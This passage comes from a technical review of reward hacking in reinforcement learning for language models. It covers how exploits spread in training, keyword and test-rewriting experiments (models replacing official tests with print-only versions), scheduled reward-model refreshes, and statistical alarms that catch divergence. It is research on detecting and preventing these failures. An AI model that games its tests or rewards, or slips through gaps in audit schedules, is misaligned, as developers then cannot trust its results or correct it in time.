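However, a group's overall update can be small even when one rollout has a large advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a group's update is proportional to $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ attempts pass. A lone success in 16 therefore moves the policy about half as much as an even split, or less than a quarter as much without the division by $\sigma$.

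A group produces no update if all its attempts pass or all fail. If an exploit is the only way to pass and the policy uses it in 0.1% of attempts, 98% of groups of 16 produce no update. In this case, Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives an average update only 12% as large as the idealized GRPO equation implies, so the real wait is longer than in the table.

By the same arithmetic, honest successes slow the spread of hacking by shrinking the hack's advantage. If eight of the other 15 attempts pass honestly, the advantage drops from 3.9 to 0.9. If all 15 pass, it drops to zero, because every attempt gets the same reward.

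#### When hacks and honest answers earn the same

A verifier that accepts a hack usually gives it the same reward as a correct answer. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two behaviors tie for the highest reward, the ordinary gradient keeps widening the lead of whichever was more common at the start. This may be why six of the eight off-the-shelf models in *Countdown-Code* got better at arithmetic rather than hacking, even with the loophole open. One of those six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked only after fine-tuning on data that included some cheats, but its hacking then peaked at about 96%, compared with 60% for a smaller model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

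Training a language model on one behavior can change another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* allows for this in its analysis of the share of accepted answers that are hacks. One effect in the analysis always favors hacks, and it strengthens as their share grows. The other depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. If those changes favor correct answers over hacks strongly enough, the share of hacks shrinks, so the feedback loop does not guarantee a takeover.

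Random verifier errors have a much milder effect. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks while deliberately corrupting the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy improved as long as the verifier passed correct answers more often than wrong ones, and their analysis predicts that such noise only slows learning. An exploit is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors because the verifier accepts it every time, so training keeps reinforcing the same behavior.

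### The hidden-keyword experiments

The clearest experimental test of how rarity affects timing is Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was

$$(1-w)\times\text{visible}+w\times\text{hidden},$$

where the visible part scored the writing task that the model was given and the hidden part depended on whether the answer contained a secret keyword. The prompt never mentioned the keyword. This makes the hack easy to count, though it is a much simpler trick than rewriting a test file.

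To vary rarity, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest and used a different keyword in each run.

| Keyword | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Midnight" and "forgotten" fit the replicator equation well, both with $s$ at about 0.23. At that speed, though, "copper" should have taken 25 steps and "Tuesday" under 30. The ordinary gradient and GRPO would both produce the extra delay for rare words. With a single speed for all the words, the idealized GRPO equation gives about 9 steps for "forgotten", 23 for "midnight", 43 for "ocean", 53 for "copper" and 73 for "Tuesday". That is a decent fit for such a crude model, although the time for "Tuesday"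 is still too short.

The lowest rates in the table are uncertain. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If Prime Intellect measured them that way, the true order of "copper" and "ocean" could easily be reversed. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a higher starting rate also did not always lead to an earlier onset.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to take off and that rare ones just take longer. The experiment supports this only for exploits that appear in at least about one rollout in 600. At 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, so it was easy to discover. An exploit with a rate of one in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing during the 100 steps. In Rad and colleagues' equations, training cannot amplify a behavior whose probability is exactly zero. Language models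 rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a rare enough behavior is unlikely to appear during a run of fixed length, so training is unlikely to amplify it.

#### Three phases, and a peak that arrives with the hack

Prime Intellect describes three phases in a further experiment with the keyword "silver". The share of answers containing the word first stays near zero, then climbs to about half over roughly 20 steps, and finally passes 50% and stays there, in a stage the company calls liftoff. In every run that hacked, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of liftoff, when 34% to 58% of answers contained the word.

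The variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%, and liftoff begins at 50%, so the variance almost has to peak as liftoff begins. The peak confirms that the push toward the exploit is strongest in the middle of the climb, but a developer who waited for it would get no advance warning.

#### When the honest task stops teaching

Prime Intellect also kept the keyword fixed and changed how it scored the visible task. The prompts asked for short pieces of writing with constraints such as exactly five sentences and no commas.

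| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score | Steps for the keyword to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking started soonest when the model could not do the honest task, and later when it could still improve at it. In another run, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The ban made hacking worse, apparently because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score stopped improving and the keyword was the only remaining way to gain reward.

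The gaps between 47, 51 and 58 steps are no larger than those Deng and colleagues saw when repeating a single recipe, so the middle of this ranking may not be reliable. The result for tasks that were too easy also depends on the form of the reward. Here the keyword raised the score even when the visible part was perfect. With a test suite that returns only pass or fail, a model that always passes honestly gains nothing by cheating, but tasks the model can't solve are a problem under either kind of reward.

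### A hack that failed before it worked

The Phi and Llama runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* test the effect of scarce honest reward more directly. In these runs, hacking failed, receded and then returned successfully. The early attempts failed because the models replaced the official tests with their own, which still checked the answer, and their programs failed those too. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, so these rewrites earned no more than an ordinary wrong answer. The later rewrites only printed output, so the programs had no checks to fail.

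*From Rebound to Remedy* suggests that honest practice between the decline and return of test rewriting gave the models a better sense of what would pass. A simpler explanation, based on the growth model, is that test rewriting declined overall because most versions failed, while the rare version that worked earned full reward and grew from a very low level. A count of all rewrites together would then show a fall followed by a sudden return. Tracking the print-only version separately from step 0 would help decide between the two explanations.

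The experimenters then varied how much honest reward the models could get. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, the weaker programmer, still returned to it. Next they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower caps shortened the honest period and made successful hacking start earlier in both models.

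The cap is the better test because it keeps the problems the same and changes only how much the policy learns from solving them. The result comes from two models with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, both with write access to their own tests, so the exact step numbers probably won't carry over to other settings. The direction of the effect agrees with Prime Intellect's results and with the GRPO arithmetic above.

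### Why ability can act as a threshold

Until a model can carry out an exploit from start to finish, the exploit earns no reward, so training cannot amplify it. This is one explanation for the capability thresholds discussed earlier, such as the one in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator.

Suppose an exploit takes five actions in a row, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The whole sequence works once in 100,000 attempts, so at 256 rollouts per step, the model takes about 390 steps on average to find it. If the model gets each action right 30% of the time, the sequence works once in about 400 attempts, and the average falls to about two steps. With a moderate gain in skill, the model immediately finds an exploit that it would probably have missed in a short run.

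Legitimate skills can also appear suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models from two families on programming tasks. The models almost never succeeded for a long period, then improved abruptly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains such plateaus mathematically for tasks that chain many steps together. When the training problems range smoothly from easy to hard, progress on each level makes the next one learnable, and the model improves steadily. When the problems have a large gap in difficulty, reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

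This applies to exploits only by analogy, because Huang and colleagues assume that a model almost never reaches the right answer by an accidental shortcut, which excludes reward hacking from their theory. The analogy still suggests why a new exploit might appear late in a long run, as one did when Qwen3-Coder-Next began reconnecting its repositories to GitHub. Practice at ordinary software tasks also makes a model better with the tools that an exploit needs.

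Training can change a model's behavior drastically when the model already has the ability it needs. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer in one of two personas, each of which would answer questions under one label and refuse them under the other. After reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with one label, the model almost always chose the persona that answers under that label. Its accuracy on the same questions under the other label fell from 40% to zero, although it had lost none of its knowledge.

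### Little warning, then tens of steps

A developer has very little evidence of hacking during the wait. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a developer cannot detect hacking from the verifier's own records, however complete they are. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the records would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were hacks. Telling these cases apart requires outside knowledge, for example from a person who recognizes a rigged test.

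However, people can read only a small sample of rollouts. Someone who reads 20 rollouts from a single step doesn't have an even chance of seeing the exploit until the hack rate reaches about 3.4%. Hacking then passes 50% about 33 steps later in the illustration with $s=0.1$, and about 11 steps later on the idealized GRPO curve.

A fixed schedule can easily miss a window this short. If refreshes come every 200 steps and take-off can begin at any point between them, a refresh falls during the 46-step climb from 1% to 50% less than a quarter of the time. Otherwise, developers inspect the reward source either while the exploit is too rare to notice or after it has taken over. If hacking spreads as slowly as in Wang and colleagues' format run, the same schedule would give developers about six chances to catch it.

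## Refreshing on a fixed schedule

Since at least 2019, developers who train language models on human preferences have refreshed their reward models on a schedule, sometimes weekly. The practice seems to work well against the slow decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Developers did not design it for an exploit that becomes dominant within fifty steps, and the experiments below did not test that case.

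### One cycle for a human-trained reward model

Each cycle starts with developers sampling pairs of answers to the same prompts. If both answers in a pair come from the current policy, and it uses an exploit in a share $p$ of its answers, only $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs contain one answer that uses the exploit and one honest answer. These are the pairs that teach a reward model to prefer honesty. They make up 0.2% of all pairs at a hack rate of 0.1%, 50% at a rate of 50%, and only 2% at a rate of 99%. Pairing each new answer with one from an older checkpoint that doesn't hack raises the share to 99% when the hack rate is 99%, but doesn't raise it when the hack rate is 0.1%.

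In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew summaries of Reddit posts from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human writers and several baseline models.

Next, people compare the answers. Their standards can shift over months of work. To detect such a shift, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare human-written summaries with those of a fixed baseline model in most batches. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the human-written summary stayed roughly constant.

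Developers then retrain the reward model, usually from scratch on all the labels collected so far, so that it still grades ordinary answers well. They test it on comparisons held out from training. For *Llama 2* (2023), its family of open chat models, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. Such a test can't reveal a hack that is missing from the batch.

Finally, training resumes from either the current policy or a copy made before reinforcement learning. The training algorithm may also need a partial reset, because many algorithms learn to predict how much reward the policy will get, and those predictions are wrong once the reward model changes. Ackermann and colleagues discard these predictions at each refresh.

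#### AI judges and verifiers

For an AI judge, people or a stronger model can provide the labels, and the repair is a new rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes criteria that have loopholes from new behaviors that no criterion covers. Rewriting a rubric can also do damage. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors but preserves what the original rubric required. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs the model that updates the rubric that drastic changes can destabilize a policy that is learning well.

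Rerunning a programmatic verifier's old checks gives the same results every time, so a scheduled refresh would have to include a new search for exploits. Developers could take the latest checkpoint, ask it to cheat in each environment, repair any checks it exploits, and put the repairs through gates like those of Lu and colleagues. However, the evidence on fixed intervals comes from reward models and AI judges.

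### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) began with nearly continuous refresh of the reward model for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 policy. They trained the reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times during the run, while raters kept labelling the current policy's answers.

They compared this with a reward model trained once, on the same number of labels, all for the original model's answers. With 60,000 labels, raters preferred the refreshed version's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% for news articles. Refreshing made no difference on simpler tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully. The summarization gain may be partly luck, since raters also preferred a Reddit policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with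 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

The 19 refreshes were not evenly spaced in time. Ziegler and colleagues aimed to have

$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left(1-(1-n/n_{\max})^2\right)$$

labels before attempt $n$ of $n_{\max}$, where $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the final total. They retrained at evenly spaced label counts. If these divided the new labels into 20 equal parts, the refreshes in the summarization runs were about 100 training steps apart at first and about 360 apart by the end. The last 22% of training then had no refresh at all. This makes sense if the policy changes fastest early on, but it leaves the longest gaps late in training, when some exploits first appear.

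The refreshed policies still learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Twenty successive reward models failed to discourage the copying, presumably because the raters kept approving it.

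Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed their problems on collecting labels continuously. Low-quality labels could reach the reward model before anyone had identified the rater who produced them, and a bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, retraining the reward model after each batch and then training the policy against the frozen reward model before collecting the next.

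Stiennon and colleagues took this batched approach and worked much more closely with their raters. In the 2019 study, with four options to choose from, researchers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46% of the time. In 2020, with two options, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time, so the raters now matched the researchers. Batching gave the team time for this supervision, but the two changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated.

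"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained policies increasingly hard against an earlier reward model without refreshing it. The summaries improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

#### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022, Anthropic adopted a roughly weekly cycle of retraining its reward model and policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data had too few high-scoring answers. So they trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers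 less varied, they offered the crowdworkers several checkpoints at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number, split evenly between early data, data from models that picked their highest-scoring answers, and data from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is good evidence that newer answers make better training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly timing.

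Meta also collected comparisons weekly for *Llama 2*, eventually more than a million, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Raters compared answers from the latest version before Meta trained the next. Meta watched for hacking with a second reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. Meta suggested that the regular updates may have helped. That is plausible, but Meta had no comparison run without updates, and the first few versions learned by imitating the best of several sampled answers rather than by step-by-step reinforcement learning.

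*Llama 2* also shows that a week can be much longer than a training run. Meta's reinforcement learning runs lasted 200 to 400 steps, and a step on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so an entire run would take 18 to 37 hours. At that speed, a weekly refresh would happen between runs.

None of these teams compared different refresh intervals. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of a similar cycle for agents that build towers in a simulated room, but leaves open how best to alternate training with data collection.

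### Four rounds under controlled conditions

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most careful study of repeated refresh. Its policy had 410 million parameters, and most of its reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward in place of human raters.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. A new small reward model learned from these choices, and a policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers compared the proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated nearly every setting eight times.

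Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model still had a positive gold reward at that divergence. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold rewards remained after four.

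Average scores overstated the agreement between the two reward models. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, which diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from where it started.

They varied three parts of the cycle:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling did best |
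| Reward model to train against | Latest only; mean or lowest score across all rounds' models; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to pooling |
| Starting point for the policy | The original model; partway back to it; the latest policy | The original model did best |

The advantage of pooling may come mostly from having more data. By round four, the pooled set was four times the size of the others. The fixed-size sample, which mixed old and new labels without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

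The starting point matters more for hacking. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite new labels and a new reward model each time. Policies that restarted from the original model, with labels combined in the same way, improved every round. Going partway back to the original model helped on average but did not fix the most overoptimized runs. Refreshing the reward source may therefore do little for a policy that has already learned to exploit it. Restarting also discards whatever useful behavior the policy had learned.

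These results probably overstate how well scheduled refresh works. The simulated rater made no mistakes from fatigue or deception. From the second round on, the fresh labels also covered a policy that had already trained for 6,000 steps against a flawed reward model, so there was plenty of bad behavior to label. A refresh shortly before the onset of reward hacking would not have as much to label.

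### Refreshing at every step

A language model can write new rubric criteria at every training step, which is too often for human raters to label a new batch. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu* for a policy with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and writes long, cited answers. Each question had its own list of criteria. At every step, GPT-4.1 read all of the policy's answers to a question and proposed additions to the list. Some rewarded strengths the list had missed, and others penalized faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to score better on citations.

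To keep the list from growing without limit, Shao and colleagues discarded any added criterion on which every answer scored the same, and kept those with the largest standard deviation. This is sensible for training the policy, but it can remove criteria that guard against rare exploits. If one answer in 16 uses an exploit, a criterion against it has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers meet, so it could easily be discarded. If the policy stops using the exploit, all its answers score the same on that criterion, so it is discarded. The exploit could then return, with no criterion against it until GPT-4.1 detected it again.

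Reinforcement learning raised *DR Tulu*'s average across four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The gain comes from the whole method, including separate rewards for format, search and citations.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to compare eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control policy at each step and turn the differences into about eight new criteria. Scores were up to 8% higher than with fixed rubrics. The researchers were partly responding to self-praise, which Wang and colleagues later planted in CHERRL.

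The control can be either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Using the previous policy worked about as well on the benchmarks, but it seems riskier for catching hacks. Once hacking is common, two consecutive versions of the policy will both do it, so comparing them won't reveal it. The original model would still differ from the current policy.

Both methods also write criteria for one question at a time. After they add a penalty for an exploit on one question, the same exploit still goes unpenalized on thousands of others until the model finds it there too. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with coding environments until they copied each fix to similar environments.

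#### Correcting a reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues come closest to continuously refreshing a reward model, by reweighting old comparisons to suit the current policy. On a summarization task judged by a larger reward model, a policy with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training, 71.4% with one corrected reward model and 73.6% with two.

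Much of this gain may come from a change to the drift penalty rather than from the reweighting. At each refresh, the researchers also made the penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with two corrections reached 71.7%. The weights were also so mild that a pair of answers the current policy was a million times more likely to produce counted only about 1% more.

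More frequent correction made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues retrained after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples, and the longest interval did best. They suspect that at shorter intervals the algorithm's predictions of future reward, which restart at each refresh, did not have time to become accurate.

### What a schedule does well

A scheduled refresh doesn't rely on a detector, so it can't fail because someone measured the wrong thing. Raters who compare whole answers can mark down a flaw that no metric tracks, but only if they recognize it, as the copied summaries showed, and their instructions let them mark it down. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would not have fixed this, because the raters who tested for harm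 had been choosing the *more* harmful answer, so their labels never showed what a thoughtful reply to a difficult request looked like.

Schedules also suit slow drift, because a late refresh then loses little.

A known refresh date also helps the labelling team. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, so they had to pause training whenever labels fell behind, and they kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that raters were never idle. A team that collects labels in batches can train its raters and check their work before using the labels.

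### What it misses, and how developers can respond

A refresh that happens on schedule can still miss the hack. Suppose 0.1% of answers are hacks when developers collect 1,000 pairs, as Wolf and colleagues did in each round. The 2,000 answers will contain two hacks on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Even 15,000 pairs would include only about 30 hacks. The new reward model might well keep rewarding the exploit, and its score on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem.

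Reward hacking can also take off between two scheduled refreshes. At the training speed of Meta's largest model, the 46-step climb from 1% to 50% in the previous section's illustration would take about four hours of a week-long refresh cycle.

Developers can respond to the shortage of examples by labelling high-scoring answers instead of typical ones. Bai and colleagues did this by sampling from their best policies. Stiennon and colleagues went further for a few hundred comparisons, using summaries that an earlier reward model had ranked best out of 512. The method is well suited to finding exploits, though that wasn't their aim. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers and outscores everything else, it will rank first in 40% of sets of 512. Raters would then see it long before it became common in training.

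This method depends on the exploit scoring higher than honest work. A test suite that returns only pass or fail gives both the same score. If the policy passes honestly 30% of the time, choosing among passing answers raises the share of hacks only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The method is much more useful on tasks that the policy can't solve, where any pass is suspicious.

The other response is to refresh more often. Refreshes would have to come at least every 46 steps to fall reliably within a 46-step climb, and a fixed labelling budget would leave few new labels per refresh. Ziegler and colleagues gave up continuous collection for practical reasons, and Ackermann and colleagues got worse results from shorter intervals even though their method needs no new labels. Rubrics are easier to update quickly, but only if the model that writes them detects the exploit.

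Checking a reward source often takes less work than refreshing it often. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A developer could run such a check on a fixed schedule and trigger a refresh only when the two judges begin to disagree.

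## Alarms from proxy–gold divergence and held-out checks

Developers can't tell from a rising proxy reward whether the policy is cheating, so an alarm needs an estimate of the gold reward. They can usually obtain one for a small sample of the policy's rollouts. How early the alarm sounds depends on how often they sample, how many rollouts they check, and whether the gold estimate detects the exploit at all.

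### Where a gold estimate comes from

For a programmatic verifier, the usual gold estimate is a set of hidden tests. The policy earns reward on the visible tests, and developers run the hidden ones only as a check, ideally in a clean copy of the workspace, where tampering with test files has no effect. In an experiment on competitive programming problems, *Countdown-Code* made up to three test cases per problem visible and hid the rest.

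Hidden tests are most useful when they check a different kind of thing from the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the visible tests check features and the hidden ones check whether the program works in realistic use. Strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests showed a difference between them.

A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug. *Countdown-Code* therefore gave both sets of tests to a monitor, which looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, an AI judge and a detector of edited test files against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests improved on it only slightly. Hidden tests still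 take little enough compute to run at every training step.

When the reward source is an AI judge, developers can check it against a stronger judge or a panel of judges from other companies. *Rubric Dropout* trained against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its gold judge. Because the gold judge cost 20 times as much, it graded only periodic samples.

For a reward model trained on people's ratings, the closest thing to a gold standard is fresh labels on the current policy's answers, from experts with more time or better information than the original raters. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons cannot replace these labels. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy on such tests may not match how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning.

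### Tracking the gap

Developers score the same rollouts both ways and compare. With a pass-or-fail source, the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{proxy}-\text{gold}=P(\text{wrongly passed})-P(\text{wrongly failed}).$$

Comparing the verifier's average score with the gold average can miss hacking, because wrongly passed and wrongly rejected rollouts cancel out. If the verifier passes hacks in 5% of rollouts and rejects good work in another 5%, the two averages match exactly. Counting the wrongly passed rollouts directly is safer. *Rubric Dropout* does something similar for rubrics by tracking the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects.

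The size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores means little by itself. In *Rubric Dropout*'s main medical run, the two judges were 29 points apart early on, while both scores were still rising. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%, widening the gap to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can produce a large gap, but it cannot make one score fall while the other rises. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could do so.

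*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seems to suggest the opposite. Most of its runs scored at least slightly worse on held-out data than on public data, and the hacked runs had distinctly larger drops. But *BAITBENCH* compares finished runs with each other, and the judge that labelled them was given the held-out scores. Within a single run, the natural comparison is between the current gap and that run's earlier gap.

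An alarm triggered by a falling gold score would also miss a policy that hacks only the tasks it could never solve, because its gold score on those tasks is already zero. This case is important because hacking tends to start soonest when honest reward is scarce. For verifiers, a growing count of wrongly passed rollouts is therefore a better alarm.

### From a gap to an alarm

The simplest alarm sounds when the count in a single check reaches a limit. Such a rule ignores earlier checks, so five slightly high counts in a row mean no more to it than one. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for industrial inspection that accumulates the evidence:

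$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the count at step $t$, and the sum $S_t$ starts at zero. The allowance $k$ is higher than the usual count, so the sum normally stays near zero. Once counts regularly exceed $k$, the excess builds up, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches $h$.

Suppose a developer audits 100 rollouts at every step with a perfect gold check. The hack rate has been steady at 1%, $k$ is 3 and $h$ is 8. Then the log-odds of hacking begin to rise by 0.1 per step, as in the simple growth model. If every count equals its expected value, the sum develops like this:

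| Steps since the rise began | Hack rate | Expected hacks in 100 rollouts | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.9% | 2.9 | 0 |
| 12 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 17 | 5.2% | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 18 | 5.8% | 5.8 | 9.8 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds after 18 steps, when the hack rate is near 6%, and 28 steps before hacking reaches half of all rollouts. This is 10 steps after onset if onset is defined as a 2% hack rate, but 15 steps before onset if the threshold is 20%.

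#### False alarms against delay

Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats this tradeoff as the fundamental problem. Statisticians measure false alarms by the mean time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) calls the reciprocal of that time the false alarm rate. The time between a real change and its alarm is the detection delay. A common way to set up the test, described in the documentation of the statistical software company SAS, is to decide how long it should run on average before a false alarm and how soon it should catch a shift of a given size, then choose $h$ and $k$ to match.

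The table compares four rules on the same rise. The false-alarm figures assume that the hack rate stays at 1% and that each step's count is independent of the last.

| Rule | Mean time to a false alarm | Alarm on the expected path | Hack rate at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, $h=8$ | Over 10 million steps | Step 18 | 5.8% |
| Limit of 10 hacks in one step | About 13 million steps | Step 24 | 10% |
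| Cumulative sum, $h=3$ | About 1,600 steps | Step 15 | 4.3% |
| Limit of 6 hacks in one step | About 1,900 steps | Step 19 | 6.3% |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm four to six steps earlier than a single-step limit with a similar false alarm rate. In practice the advantage would probably be a little smaller, because a high count can occur by chance and trip the single-step limit early. The cumulative sum is still worth using, but it adds little for a developer who already checks a simple limit at every step.

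With ten million steps between false alarms, $h=8$ would be far too cautious if developers knew the baseline for certain, but they rarely do. If the gold check actually flags 2% of honest rollouts, the same rule gives a false alarm about every 2,200 steps, and at 3% it gives one every few dozen steps. A policy that starts attempting harder programs may well write more honest bugs that only the hidden tests catch, so developers have to keep re-estimating the baseline during training.

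Page's test is provably optimal, in a worst-case sense, when a process jumps from one known level to another and stays there, but reward hacking keeps growing. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts the test to signals that grow after the change. For each possible starting time, the adapted test checks how well the later observations fit the expected growth. Using it for reward hacking would require knowing the growth curve in advance, and the curves measured so far differ too much for that.

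#### How often to check

The interval between checks matters far more than the choice of rule. Suppose the developer audits 100 rollouts every 100 steps, and one audit finds a hack rate of 1% just as the rise begins, while the next finds 99.6%. No setting of $h$ or $k$ helps, because the whole rise happened between the two audits.

Auditing 100 rollouts every ten steps is a reasonable compromise. It requires a tenth as much auditing as checking every step, and on the expected path the same cumulative sum triggers the alarm at step 30, when the hack rate is 17%. For slower hacks, even a check every 100 steps leaves time to act.

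### Divergence in recorded runs

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the divergence was visible well before training failed. The policy, a small search agent, had a reward with five parts: the correctness of the answer, whether retrieved passages supported it, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Because these parts were added together, the agent could answer incorrectly and still earn points for good behavior.

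At step 500 the agent averaged 26.8% on held-out questions. By step 1000 it averaged 19.9%, although the training reward stood near 0.50 and about 88% of answers looked well supported. Training collapsed at step 1302. Verma then doubled the maximum answer length, in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1416. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged around step 1302, but the accompanying log shows that accuracy had already dropped 300 steps earlier. An alarm on held-out accuracy could have stopped the run then, when the reward alone gave no reason to stop it.

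Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge scoring its answers against rubrics. As a check, every 25 training iterations, three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 fixed prompts against the same rubrics.

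Mahmoud and colleagues' main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the policy has just learned, meaning the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. It is the share of these criteria that all three panel judges reject, weighted by each criterion's importance in the rubric.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
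|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

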